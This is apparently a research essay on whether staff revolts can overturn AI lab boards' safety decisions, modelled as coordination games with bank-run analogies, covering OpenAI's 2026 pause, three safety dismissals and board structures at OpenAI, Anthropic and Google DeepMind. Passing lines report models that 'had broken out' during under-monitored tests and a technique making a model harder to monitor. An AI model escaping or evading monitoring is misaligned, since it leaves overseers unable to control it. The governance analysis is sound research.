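| Position of the company's leaders | Most executives opposed the board | The chief executive announced the pause, and the chief scientist favoured caution |
| Job offer to all staff | From Microsoft | None known |
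| What staff stood to lose | A popular leader and an imminent share sale | Time on some projects |

Several of these differences would have made joining a revolt less attractive. In 2023, signatories could expect goodwill from Altman if he returned. In 2026, overturning the pause would have meant defeating Altman, so there would have been no victorious leader to reward those who joined. Suppose, in the units of the earlier lab example, that this lowers the reward for joining, g, from 3 to 1 and the penalty for abstaining, p, from 2 to 1. If the cost of joining, k, stays at 2, the cost ratio rises to 1 and θ* falls to zero. Staff would then have no reason to join even if they were certain of success.

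A simpler explanation is that few people wanted to overturn the pause. Pachocki, the chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. If most staff agreed with him, they had no reason to organize a revolt. The incident, the explanation, the leaders' support and the lack of a job offer all coincided, so one case is not enough to tell which mattered most.

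Staff also gave up little during the pause. OpenAI kept working on other projects and released Astra in early September. Altman could end the pause whenever he chose, so staff who disliked it could hope to persuade him without a public fight. A board that imposed a long pause against the chief executive's wishes would have a much harder time getting staff to accept it.

Anthropic is a partial comparison, because it decided that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. In September, one of its researchers, Jacob Coxon, resigned publicly and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who led alignment science there, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger but stayed, writing that he believed Anthropic was trying its best. Their exchange was a public signal of doubt from inside the company, but no reported wave of resignations followed. One would expect this if staff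 who share a fear disagree about whether leaving would help.

### Three dismissals

On 1 September 2026, The Information, a technology news site, reported concerns that the technique behind Astra might make the model harder to monitor. A month later, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They denied being the source of the September leak, and OpenAI did not publicly accuse them of it.

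OpenAI said the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information and broken the company's trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not publish the details.

Each of the three described a different reason for being fired. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He wrote that OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that it objected to how he had communicated with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). "Talking to METR was my job", he wrote. OpenAI told Wang that she had accessed an executive's email. She replied that she had been given access for recruiting, had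 asked the IT department to remove it, and had accidentally opened a sensitive message, which she reported within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He believed that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives later questioned OpenAI about the case. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) says that OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher then at another organisation. This could suggest that the researchers were hiding a breach of the rules, but many people use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy. The three say they never gave confidential information to outsiders.

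The two accounts imply different risks for employees who speak up. Employees who follow OpenAI's rules on information can object as safely as before if the company is right, but if the researchers are right, even work that managers had approved can lead to dismissal.

| What staff believe | Cost of joining (k) | Cost ratio (c) | θ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's account | 2 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| Either account is equally likely | 3 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
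| The researchers' account | 4 | 0.8 | 0.20 |

These figures again come from the lab example, with the assumption that the researchers' account would double what an employee stands to lose by joining. They show how a dismissal that nobody fully explains can deter staff even if the company had good grounds for it. Korbak and colleagues wrote in their letter that everyone at OpenAI was "left guessing where the line is". Because the dismissals were front-page news, each employee also knew that colleagues were guessing, and could expect less support from them.

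Making it riskier for staff to speak out mainly protects the decisions of whoever they expect to be in charge afterwards. The dismissals could deter a revolt against Altman's management, including one by staff who thought it was neglecting safety. They would do little to protect a board that tried to overrule Altman, because staff who expected him to win would be more afraid of failing to support him. That would raise p and make a revolt against the board easier.

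Wang urged remaining employees to "take a stand now". The three ended their letter with "OpenAI is nothing without its people", a line staff had posted in support of Altman in November 2023. This time no mass letter or walkout is known to have followed. Perhaps the dismissals frightened staff, or most believed the company, or they sympathised but saw no chance of success.

### What the successful efforts had in common

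| Episode | Public signal | Who acted | Cost of joining | Who opposed them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's ethics council, 2019 | List of members | Nearly 2,500 staff | A signature, with more risk for organisers | Management, for a few days | Google closed the council |
| Gebru's departure, 2020 | Her public account | Nearly 600 staff in the first days | A signature | Management | Gebru did not return |
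| OpenAI's exit agreements, 2024 | Vox's report | Unknown number | Awkward questions, or lost equity for former staff | Management, for a few days | OpenAI dropped the terms |
| Sit-ins over Nimbus, 2024 | The protests themselves | Unknown number | Dismissal for 50 people | Management | Google kept the contract |
| Brockman's donations, 2026 | The fund's announcement of his pledge | Unknown number | Criticism of a senior executive, and donors' own money | Brockman, at first | No second donation |
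| Pacing the Frontier, 2026 | The statement itself | 1,171 at launch, later over 1,200 | Almost nothing | No lab | Labs supported the idea |
| OpenAI's partial pause, 2026 | OpenAI's announcement | Nobody known | Unknown | Nobody known | The pause went ahead |
| OpenAI's dismissals, 2026 | Press reports and the researchers' letter | The three, and few others in public | Possibly one's job | Management | OpenAI stood by its decision |

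Staff succeeded when the other side had little to lose by giving way. Google gave up a council that had never met, OpenAI gave up a threat that it said it had never carried out, and Brockman kept his money. Staff failed when they challenged a valuable contract or a dismissal that management had defended in public. In the models' terms, the successful efforts targeted decisions with a low θ, which a small, committed group can overturn regardless of what other staff expect. These successes are therefore weak evidence for self-fulfilling revolts, and none is known to have involved the kind of collective threat to leave that made November 2023 resemble a bank run.

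The size of a protest was a poor guide to its success. Nearly 600 signatures did not help Gebru, while an unknown number of questions at a meeting helped change OpenAI's contracts. Publicity seems to have mattered most for the exit agreements, where secrecy had kept people from comparing what they knew, and less where staff could already see one another's objections.

Staff in these episodes mostly asked for more caution, more openness or stricter ethics. This is mildly reassuring for a board that wants to make a safety decision, but few of the requests would have required the staff to give anything up. They might react differently to a long pause that reduced the value of their shares, especially at a company preparing to sell shares to the public, as OpenAI and Anthropic were in 2026.

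### Disputes that never reach the press

Reporters are more likely to hear about a staff protest that succeeds, or that ends in dismissals, than about one that fades away. Suppose staff at AI companies win 10 of 20 internal disputes. If the press covers nine of the wins and two of the losses, staff will appear to win 82 per cent of the time instead of half. The true proportions are unknown, and some successes also stay hidden, as Brockman's concession did for more than three months.

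The hardest cases to find are those in which no revolt started. Months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast to ship the models on time, according to the House Democrats' letter, which cites The New York Times. Other employees may have had the same worry without knowing that these two did. The warning became public only after the models had broken out, too late to help anyone organise against the decision to keep testing quickly.

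## How stable are safety decisions by today's lab boards?

OpenAI's directors had the legal authority to dismiss Altman in 2023, but they could not make the dismissal last. Since then, OpenAI has restructured and Anthropic has sold shares to the public. Both companies now have bodies with a formal duty to consider more than profit, but how effectively those bodies can use their authority depends on what staff could do in response.

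### Which decisions are easiest to overturn?

Both a decision's strength, θ, and the critical strength, θ*, depend on what the board has decided.

A board can reverse the dismissal of a chief executive in an afternoon, and the returning executive can reward supporters. A pause in training has to last for weeks or months, so staff can revolt against it more than once. A board can withhold a model just by continuing to refuse its release, and most staff can get on with other work. A blocked contract soon becomes hard to recover because the customer signs with another company. Few staff may want it back, since Google's workers protested against a contract.

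The figures below are invented to illustrate these differences and use the same units as the earlier lab example. An employee gives up 2 by joining the revolt, or 0.5 if a rival offers everyone a job.

| Decision | Strength (θ) | Reward for joining (g) | Penalty for abstaining (p) | Cost ratio (c) | θ* | θ* with a job offer to all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a chief executive | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
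| A long pause that the chief executive opposes | 0.4 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Withholding one model | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Blocking a contract | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 |

A staff revolt would overturn only the first two decisions without a job offer, but all four with one. The ranking could change in a particular case. For example, a contract that pays for most of a lab's computing power would be much harder to block, because investors and suppliers would object as well as staff.

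### OpenAI's two boards

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, only the Foundation's board can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

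The committee can therefore withhold a model. It can probably also stop a model's training, because its remit covers development. The memorandum mentions no power to dismiss executives, so if the company's directors refused to remove a chief executive, the Foundation would have to replace those directors first. It is unclear whether the committee could block a contract. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that criticised the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has not publicly explained what counts as a safety and security decision, and asks whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

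The committee has used some of its authority. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that it had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He said there had been no pushback. But staff have little reason to organise against a delay when they expect the model to come out anyway, so this doesn't show that a refusal to release a model would survive staff opposition.

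A harder decision would need support from people with duties to both organisations. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical campaign site, only two of the Foundation's 11 directors are not on the company's board. Two is the minimum that Delaware required, as Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) shows. If the Foundation decides by simple majority, replacing the company's board would take six votes, at least four of them from directors who sit on that board.

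The two exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined the Foundation's board and the committee in September 2026. According to the OpenAI Foundation, Christiano can attend the company's board meetings but cannot vote. In Christiano (2026), *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. OpenAI therefore has at least one overseer who might favour a costly safety decision.

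The committee's members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had dedicated staff to help them oversee the company. If there are no such staff, the members must get their information from the people whose work they might stop, much as the 2023 board relied on Murati. The Foundation could change this by requesting employees from the company, which must lend them, and the Foundation has the final say on what it reasonably needs.

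One way of giving in to a staff revolt would now take longer, because the Foundation must give the California Attorney General at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or gives up its sole right to appoint the company's directors. The 2023 revolt, by comparison, lasted five days. However, the directors could still resign or reverse a decision overnight, and those were the signatories' demands in 2023.

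The rule that directors consider only the mission offers limited protection against staff revolts. Directors could not give way to staff to protect the share price, but they could argue, as Sutskever did, that OpenAI would be no use to the mission without its staff.

### Anthropic's trust, founders and staff

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, chose four of the company's seven directors. Shareholders elect the other three, but *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the seven co-founders control that vote through a single share carrying 50.1 per cent of it. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 therefore gave outside investors no way to vote out the board.

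The trust cannot itself pause training. Anthropic's filing denies the trustees any authority over strategy or daily management, so they influence safety decisions mainly through the directors they choose (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Anthropic, 2023) says the trust should focus mainly on extreme events, for instance by making sure leaders have reason to test models for catastrophic risks before rushing them to market.

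A vacancy can leave the trust with a majority of seats but not of votes. In early October 2026, one of the trust's four seats was empty because a director had resigned in May (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). That left three trust directors and three others, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who could break a tie. The trust's directors could not then have imposed a pause that the other three opposed.

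Anthropic's structure also gives staff a formal role that OpenAI's staff lacked in 2023. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes a special class of shares for employees other than the co-founders, with votes on "certain limited matters" and no claim on profits. Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Popular AI says the employees' votes cover specified protections, so they probably concern who controls the company rather than whether to release a particular model.

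If staff can help to overrule the trust by voting, they may not need to threaten to leave. Unlike someone deciding whether to join a revolt, an employee who can vote without personal risk has little reason to guess what colleagues will do, so the trust would lose only if enough staff disagreed with it. The outcome would depend less on what staff expect of each other, but the trust's position would be no safer.

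A pause that Anthropic's founders supported would probably be stable, since they control three board seats and include the chief executive, whom staff would otherwise rally behind. A pause that the trust's directors imposed on the founders would be much less stable. Anthropic's directors must also balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's public purpose, so they could reverse a costly pause partly to protect shareholders. OpenAI's directors are not allowed to give that reason for a safety decision.

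### Google DeepMind and its parent

Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold about half of the shareholder votes. No outside foundation or trust chooses the lab's managers. Alphabet's executives can overrule them, so a decision by the managers to withhold a model stands only if those executives allow it.

Staff would find it much harder to overturn a safety decision that Alphabet's leaders wanted. Alphabet's search and advertising businesses would still make money if many of its AI researchers left, whereas a company that sells little except AI might not survive. But Alphabet is also less likely to make a safety decision against its commercial interests, because there is nobody with power over it whose job is to disregard revenue.

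Staff at the three labs have different threats available to them, and would learn of a board's weakness in different ways.

| Lab | What staff could threaten | What leaving would cost them | What would publicly reveal weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A mass departure, or the loss of a few researchers whom rivals want | Unvested shares, and possibly a place in the next share sale | A director resigns, or the Foundation reopens its own decision |
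| Anthropic | The same, or siding with the founders against the trust | Unvested shares | The founders and the trust's directors disagree in public |
| Google DeepMind | The departure of senior researchers | Unvested Alphabet shares | Alphabet announces a release that the lab had delayed |

Some signals will be ambiguous. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from models. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI replied that the team still existed. Staff who read both accounts might disagree about whether OpenAI's commitment to safety had weakened, but they would all know that their colleagues had reason to question it.

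### What has changed since 2023

OpenAI has grown from about 770 employees to about 4,500. The formula θ* = 1 − c does not include the number of staff, but growth affects c, which is what an employee stands to lose by joining. Microsoft could plausibly hire 770 people, but few companies could quickly hire 4,500. A credible job offer to everyone, which makes all four decisions in the first table fall, is therefore less likely.

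Each employee's signature also matters less. Shadmehr estimates that an employee hoping to save $1 million in shares would now gain about $220 on average by joining a revolt, compared with $1,300 in 2023.

Growth may also have made OpenAI more vulnerable to a small group. If it has forty researchers it cannot replace, they would have been 5 per cent of its staff in 2023 but are less than 1 per cent now. If the board would reverse a decision because those forty left, the decision's strength is below 0.01, however many other employees support it. Growth therefore seems to protect boards more from mass revolts than from a few important researchers.

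Competition for researchers makes such a group more dangerous. The news site Parameter reports that Meta has put together pay packages worth up to $300 million for elite researchers. Someone with an offer like that risks little by threatening to leave. But companies usually make such offers privately, so they don't embolden the rest of the staff as Microsoft's public offer did. Many of the researchers most willing to leave may also have left already.

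Large share sales have mixed effects on the risk of a staff revolt. Parameter, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025, an average of about $11 million each. About 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million. These sellers can more easily afford to quit, but less of their money now depends on the company's next decision.

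Most of OpenAI's staff were not among the sellers. The company made employees hold shares for two years before selling, so many recent recruits could not yet sell. A board that made a safety decision just before their first chance to sell would face the same resentment as the 2023 board, which put a sale in doubt. Whether equity now makes revolts more or less likely depends on how many staff have sold and how many are still waiting to, and nobody has published those figures.

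Staff at a listed company don't have to wait for occasional share sales. They can sell vested shares on most days once any initial restrictions end, so no single decision determines whether they get paid. But a listing also creates a new public signal, the share price. Anthropic's shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November 2026, against an offer price of $83, as Zinner reports. If they fell by a fifth after the board announced a pause, all employees would see within hours how much investors thought the pause would cost. A rise on rumours that the board was wavering could be even more damaging, because it would suggest that investors expected the board to reverse its decision.

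Listed companies in the United States must also report a director's departure within four business days and, if the director resigned over a disagreement with the company, describe that disagreement. This would make it harder for a lab's board to hide a split. OpenAI has put off listing until 2027, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to confirm that the Foundation will keep its power over the company's directors after the listing.

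More staff now say publicly that they favour caution. The OpenAI employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* might stay out of a revolt against a pause, and might even threaten to leave if executives ended the pause too early. But some of the people best placed to lead such staff have left. Axios lists Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, and Joshua Achiam, its former head of mission alignment, among recent departures. It is hard to tell whether the cautious side has gained or lost influence overall.

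Politicians are now involved too. Constantin reported that the House Democrats who questioned OpenAI about its three dismissals also asked it to keep its most capable models paused until independent oversight was in place. If the board gave in to its staff now, it would have to explain itself to legislators and two attorneys general, which should make it somewhat more determined to resist. In 2023, almost all the outside pressure on the board came from investors who wanted Altman back.

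Automation could eventually matter more than any of these changes. Christiano cites OpenAI's prediction that AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months, though he thinks it could take anywhere from several months to several years. A lab that could continue without most of its researchers would be harmed less if they left, so its board's safety decisions would be more stable. But staff would also lose much of their power to stop a board or chief executive that neglected safety.

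### Decisions that never become visible

A revolt can affect a board that never experiences one. Suppose a board gains 10 if its decision stands and loses 30 if it falls, perhaps because the directors would lose their seats as well as the argument. If the decision has a probability q of falling, the board can expect to gain

10(1 − q) − 30q = 10 − 40q

This is positive only if q is below 25 per cent. A board that thinks the risk is higher will do better by leaving the matter alone.

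This can happen without anyone making a threat. In the first table, a decision to withhold a model stands unless a rival offers everyone a job. If the board thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of such an offer, it will allow the release, even if no employee has complained and no rival has shown interest.

The board's record will then make it look more secure than it is. Suppose the board considers ten safety decisions, whose chances of being overturned by staff are 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 per cent, and takes only the first four. If their outcomes are independent, there is a 58 per cent chance that all four stand. In that case, an outsider would see that staff had never overturned a decision, but not that the board had abandoned six. If the board had taken all ten, it could have expected staff to overturn about four.

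The threat of a staff revolt deters moderately useful precautions, such as holding back a model for three months of extra tests, more easily than decisions the board thinks would prevent a disaster. For a decision of the second kind, the board might value success at 90 instead of 10, and would then act unless its chance of falling exceeded 75 per cent. Directors rarely know in advance which precautions will prevent a disaster, so they may give up some that matter a great deal.

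A board can also scale a decision down instead of dropping it, for example by asking for a short delay when it would have preferred a refusal. The two delays Kolter described could be such compromises, but it is just as possible that the committee wanted only a delay each time. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose when and how the committee has used its powers. That disclosure would leave out any refusal the committee considered but decided not to risk, so an investigator would also need minutes or testimony about proposals that never reached a vote.

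## Which designs make a self-fulfilling revolt less likely?

Before a board announces a decision, it can prepare for a revolt by raising the cost ratio, c, so that joining is worthwhile for fewer people, or by raising the decision's strength, θ, so that more people must join. It can also change what staff learn in public, and when. Bank regulators have tried versions of most of these measures, some of which made runs worse.

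| Design | What it changes | Counterpart in finance |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteeing staff equity during a dispute | Raises c | Deposit insurance |
| Reserves of money and computing power | Raises θ | Lender of last resort |
| Partners agreeing not to hire staff en masse | Raises c | Capital controls |
| Support for pivotal people | Raises c for them, and lowers the turnout others expect | Targeted investment subsidies |
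| Cooling-off periods and staged decisions | When staff must choose, and what they know by then | Suspension of withdrawals |
| Independent review and reasons on the first day | The public signal, z | Bank stress tests |
| A promise to release findings if staff waver | Later public signals | A central bank's promise to step in |
| A secret ballot | Who can see the count, and who joined | Keeping emergency borrowers' names secret |

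### Protecting staff equity

In Diamond's example of a bank with a hundred depositors, anyone who waits while the rest withdraw gets nothing. Deposit insurance removes that danger. If the government promises $1.81 to everyone who waits, waiting pays more than withdrawing, no matter what the others do. Nobody runs on the bank, so in the model the government never has to pay.

A lab could protect its employees' shares in a similar way. Suppose an employee would forfeit unvested shares worth $200,000 by leaving. If half the staff go and the shares lose 80 per cent of their value, the employee would forfeit only $40,000 by following them. A guaranteed price for everyone still employed on the vesting date would keep the loss at $200,000 however many colleagues left. This raises the cost of resigning, though it does less to deter people from signing a letter that says they "may" resign. If the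 guarantee also covered people who left, it would make leaving safer and lower c.

A lab could also ask the buyers in a tender offer to commit to the sale even if the chief executive changes. This would lower g and p. Waiting for the sale to close might have done the same in 2023.

The evidence from deposit insurance is mixed. About 4,000 American banks closed in 1933. Federal deposit insurance began in January 1934, and only nine insured banks failed that year, although the economy was recovering and the government had already closed many of the weakest banks. But a study of 61 countries from 1980 to 1997 by the economists Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache found that explicit deposit insurance tended to make banking crises more likely, especially where institutions were weak. Insured depositors have little reason to watch how their bank uses their money, and staff with guaranteed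 equity would similarly have less reason to care whether a board was ruining the company.

A guarantee also works only if staff believe the guarantor can pay. *Informational Puts* (Koh, Sanguanmoo and Uzui, 2024) notes that even deposit insurance may not always be credible. A lab cannot raise taxes, and its own promise would be worth least after a mass departure, so an outside trustee would have to hold the money. For a large lab this would be a huge sum, since OpenAI's staff sold $6.6 billion of shares in a single sale in 2025. No guarantee would have removed Rosie Campbell's fear that OpenAI would disintegrate.

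### Money and computing power for emergencies

A central bank acts as a lender of last resort when it lends to a solvent bank that cannot raise cash fast enough. In *Coordination Failures and the Lender of Last Resort*, Rochet and Vives (2004) show that a bank might need such a loan even in a model with a single equilibrium, because there is some chance that nobody in the market will lend to a solvent bank. They conclude that emergency lending must work together with early intervention by regulators and an orderly way of closing banks that fail.

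A lab could strengthen its board's position with a cash reserve and a contract for computing power that the supplier cannot suspend over a governance dispute. Suppose a board would give way if 40 per cent of its staff threatened to leave, because its main investor would then withhold computing power. With its own reserves, the board could hold out until 60 per cent threatened to leave. If θ*, the threshold below which a board gives way, is 0.5, the reserves lift the board above it, and its decision stands even though staff are as willing to revolt as before. In November 2023, OpenAI depended for computing power on Microsoft, which was offering jobs to OpenAI's staff and so stood to gain if they left.

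Asking for help can start a run. On 13 September 2007, the BBC reported that Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, had asked the Bank of England for emergency support. Queues formed outside its branches the next morning and dispersed only after the government guaranteed its deposits on 17 September. A lab that sought emergency funds during a dispute would risk a similar reaction from its staff if the news leaked, so it should arrange the funds well in advance.

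Money and computers also cannot replace researchers, so reserves help a board outlast an investor more than they help it survive a staff exodus. A board can prepare its own version of the orderly closure that Rochet and Vives recommend. If it has a plan to secure its models and run essential services with a tenth of its staff, it has less to fear from an exodus, so its refusal to give way is more believable.

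### Agreements not to hire the whole staff

In the earlier examples, a job offer to all staff weakened the board's position more than any other event. A lab could ask its investors and partners to agree not to hire its staff en masse, which would keep k high. Capital controls work similarly against speculators by making it harder to move money out of a country. Malaysia imposed them in September 1998, and economists still disagree about whether they helped, partly because the worst of the Asian crisis may already have passed.

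Such agreements may be illegal. In 2010, the US Justice Department took action against six technology companies, including Apple and Google, over promises not to approach one another's employees. Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe later paid $415 million to settle a lawsuit by the employees. Since 2016, the department has warned that it may prosecute such agreements as crimes unless they are part of a genuine collaboration. A narrow clause in an investment contract that, for a few months, barred the investor from recruiting more than a few people would be easier to defend. California, where most large labs are based, is unusually hostile to any restriction on where people may work.

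An investor could instead announce unilaterally that it would not hire the whole staff. This raises fewer antitrust problems than an agreement, but the investor could abandon the policy at any time. Neither approach binds companies that have no relationship with the lab, and a rival that wanted the team would have a strong reason not to join. These agreements also reduce what other companies will pay employees who have done nothing wrong.

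### Whom to support first

A lab with a limited retention budget must decide who gets it. Sákovics and Steiner (2012), in *Who Matters in Coordination Problems?*, studied a similar problem, in which somebody subsidises investors so that a joint project succeeds. The cheapest way to make the project succeed is to subsidise people whose choices matter a lot to others but who are little affected by what others do.

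Here the joint project is keeping the decision in place, and investing means staying. Such a person might be a senior researcher whose departure would end a project that fifty people work on, but who could continue the research anywhere. A bonus for this researcher reassures the fifty, while bonuses for the fifty would do little to reassure the researcher. In an earlier version of the paper, Sákovics and Steiner also found that people who gain little from a project's success have a large effect on whether it succeeds, because they join only if they are very confident and so are the most likely to hold it back. By that reasoning, a board should spend less on its committed supporters than on influential people who care little how the dispute ends.

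Heijmans concludes instead that everyone should get partial support. The two conclusions differ because Sákovics and Steiner's planner knows which outcome is best when offering the subsidy, while Heijmans's does not and may lock everyone into the wrong outcome by promoting it too strongly. Heijmans gives the example of Hyman Rickover, the US Navy captain whose preference for light-water reactors led to their dominance of nuclear power, although better designs were already known. A board that is unsure of its decision has the same reason not to buy the loyalty of forty key people.

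Recipients of targeted payments also learn how much the lab needs them, and they may ask for more next time. If news of the payments leaks, everyone else learns that the board is worried and that it valued them less than the recipients.

A lab could instead let wavering staff identify themselves. It could offer everyone $20,000 if they stay and the revolt succeeds, in exchange for $2,000 of their next bonus. Staff who are sure the decision will stand would decline, as would those who intend to join the revolt. Only people inclined to stay who see more than a 10 per cent chance that the revolt will succeed would accept. The payment would offset the penalty for abstaining, p, for the people whose choices are most in doubt, and the lab would pay nothing to the rest. The board would have to keep the number of takers secret, because a large number would show that many people thought the board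 might lose.

### Slowing a dispute down

Diamond and Dybvig's bank can also prevent a run by suspending withdrawals. If it announces that it will pay only the first 25 depositors who ask, $68 will remain invested however many people ask. The other 75 know they will get their $1.81, so they have no reason to run. But this works only if the bank knows how many people need their money early. If 35 need it, ten of them will be locked out.

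When investors expect a fund to suspend withdrawals, they may take their money out first. Under rules that the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2014, some money market funds could charge a fee or stop withdrawals once their most liquid assets fell below 30 per cent of the total. During the pandemic panic of March 2020, investors withdrew money faster from funds that were closer to this limit, according to a 2021 study by Lei Li, Yi Li, Marco Macchiavelli and Xing Zhou. In 2023, the commission removed the funds' power to suspend withdrawals in this way.

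A lab cannot suspend resignations, but its board can act in stages. Instead of dismissing a chief executive, it might put him on leave for 30 days and commit to waiting for an investigator's report. A revolt could not then win overnight, and staff would know more by the time they had to choose. A rival's job offers might also lapse during the leave. In the earlier lab example, joining the revolt costs 2, or 0.5 if a rival will hire everyone. If there is an even chance that the offer will be gone in 30 days, the expected cost is 1.25, so the cost ratio rises from 0.10 to 0.25 and θ* falls from 0.90 to 0.75.

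The delay could equally help the other side. In 2023 Microsoft had one minute's warning and made a public job offer in less than three days. In a month, several rivals could do the same. A chief executive on leave also has time to rally supporters. The money market funds suggest that the delay should not take away anything staff can do now. If employees expected a lab to freeze share sales whenever a dispute began, the first rumour of a dispute would give them a reason to sell or leave.

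### Passing a test before the announcement

In *Bayesian Persuasion in Coordination Games* (2016), Itay Goldstein and Chong Huang study a government that commits in advance to abandon its policy if it is weaker than a certain level. If the policy is still in place, everyone knows it is at least that strong, and this may be enough to stop an attack that would otherwise have succeeded.

Suppose that in the lab model c is 0.4 and private signals have a typical error of 0.1, so that θ* is normally 0.60. The board commits to dropping any decision with a strength below 0.43 before announcing it. Staff then know that an announced decision cannot fall unless many of them join. Nobody would join alone, so there is no one to start the chain of reasoning that leads others to join. The opposite chain, which starts with people who would abstain even if everyone else joined, now continues until nobody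 joins. Decisions with a strength between 0.43 and 0.60 therefore survive, and the ones the board dropped would have fallen anyway.

The method works less well if staff know their board well. If their estimates of a decision's strength are typically off by only 0.02, the board would have to drop every decision weaker than about 0.55. The method also gives the board a reason to cheat. If staff assume that only strong decisions are announced, a board could announce a decision with a strength of 0.3 and face no revolt. Somebody other than the board therefore has to apply the test. They might check whether the directors are united, whether the interim chief executive will stand by them, and whether the lab can pay its bills for a year. OpenAI's board would probably have failed this test in 2023, because Mira Murati, its choice as interim chief executive, was soon working to bring Altman back.

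Nicolas Inostroza and Alessandro Pavan apply similar reasoning to stress tests, in which regulators estimate whether banks could survive a crisis and publish the results. *Adversarial Coordination and Public Information Design* (2023) assumes the worst case, in which investors run whenever a run could be self-fulfilling. The best test leads all investors to the same choice, so each can predict what the others will do, even though they disagree about how strong the bank is. Under some conditions, announcing only a pass or a fail achieves this.

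Bank stress tests have succeeded only when regulators were willing to fail banks and had a plan for the ones that failed. In May 2009, American regulators told 10 of the 19 largest banks to raise a total of $75 billion, and the Treasury was ready to provide whatever investors would not. Confidence in the banks recovered. In July 2010, European regulators passed Ireland's two largest banks, and four months later Ireland needed an international rescue. They passed the Franco-Belgian bank Dexia in July 2011, and it needed a rescue by October.

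Labs may soon have outsiders who could do part of this work. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's AI task force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. It also describes a bill that would place government evaluators inside the companies. According to Korbak and colleagues, the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 had asked the company to keep Altman's public promise to give independent evaluators lasting, employee-like access. An auditor already working inside a lab could quickly confirm that a model was dangerous enough to justify a pause. Checking whether a chief executive had misled the directors would take longer and require a different kind of investigator.

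The board needs its reasons ready when it announces the decision, whoever does the checking. A summary published in the first hour reaches staff before they have formed a view of what their colleagues think, whereas three days later the board has to persuade people who already know how many colleagues have signed a petition. A board that cannot publish its evidence, perhaps because doing so would identify a source, could at least publish the investigator's name, the questions asked and the conclusion.

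### Silence with a promise behind it

Koh and colleagues propose that an authority say nothing unless people start to waver. In their model, the authority wants people to hold firm, everyone sees how many are doing so, and each person can reconsider only at random moments. If too many give up, the authority releases public news that will probably make people slightly more confident but has a small chance of making them much less confident.

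Suppose staff think there is a 60 per cent chance that the board's case is strong enough to justify staying whatever their colleagues do. The authority promises to release evidence if needed. A release might have a 95 per cent chance of raising the staff's estimate to 62 per cent, and a 5 per cent chance of lowering it to 22 per cent. The average is still 60 per cent, as it must be if the news is honest. But each employee can now expect colleagues to become a little more confident after each release. Expecting colleagues to stay gives each employee a reason to stay too, so in the main model the authority never has to release anything. When the model has a limited number of people, it does so only occasionally. The authority would also be willing to keep its promise if it had to, which is often not true of threats and guarantees.

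A lab could tell staff in advance that an investigator will hold the evidence and publish the next finding whenever, say, a tenth of them have signed a letter. In 2023, OpenAI's board stayed silent without telling staff what would end the silence, so they could only guess at the reason for it.

This design needs evidence that comes in small pieces, and at least a chance that the full case would justify staying regardless of what others do. Hundreds of people signed the OpenAI letter within hours, and no investigator could have kept up. In the main model, everyone shares the same beliefs, whereas a lab's staff start with different information.

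### A secret ballot

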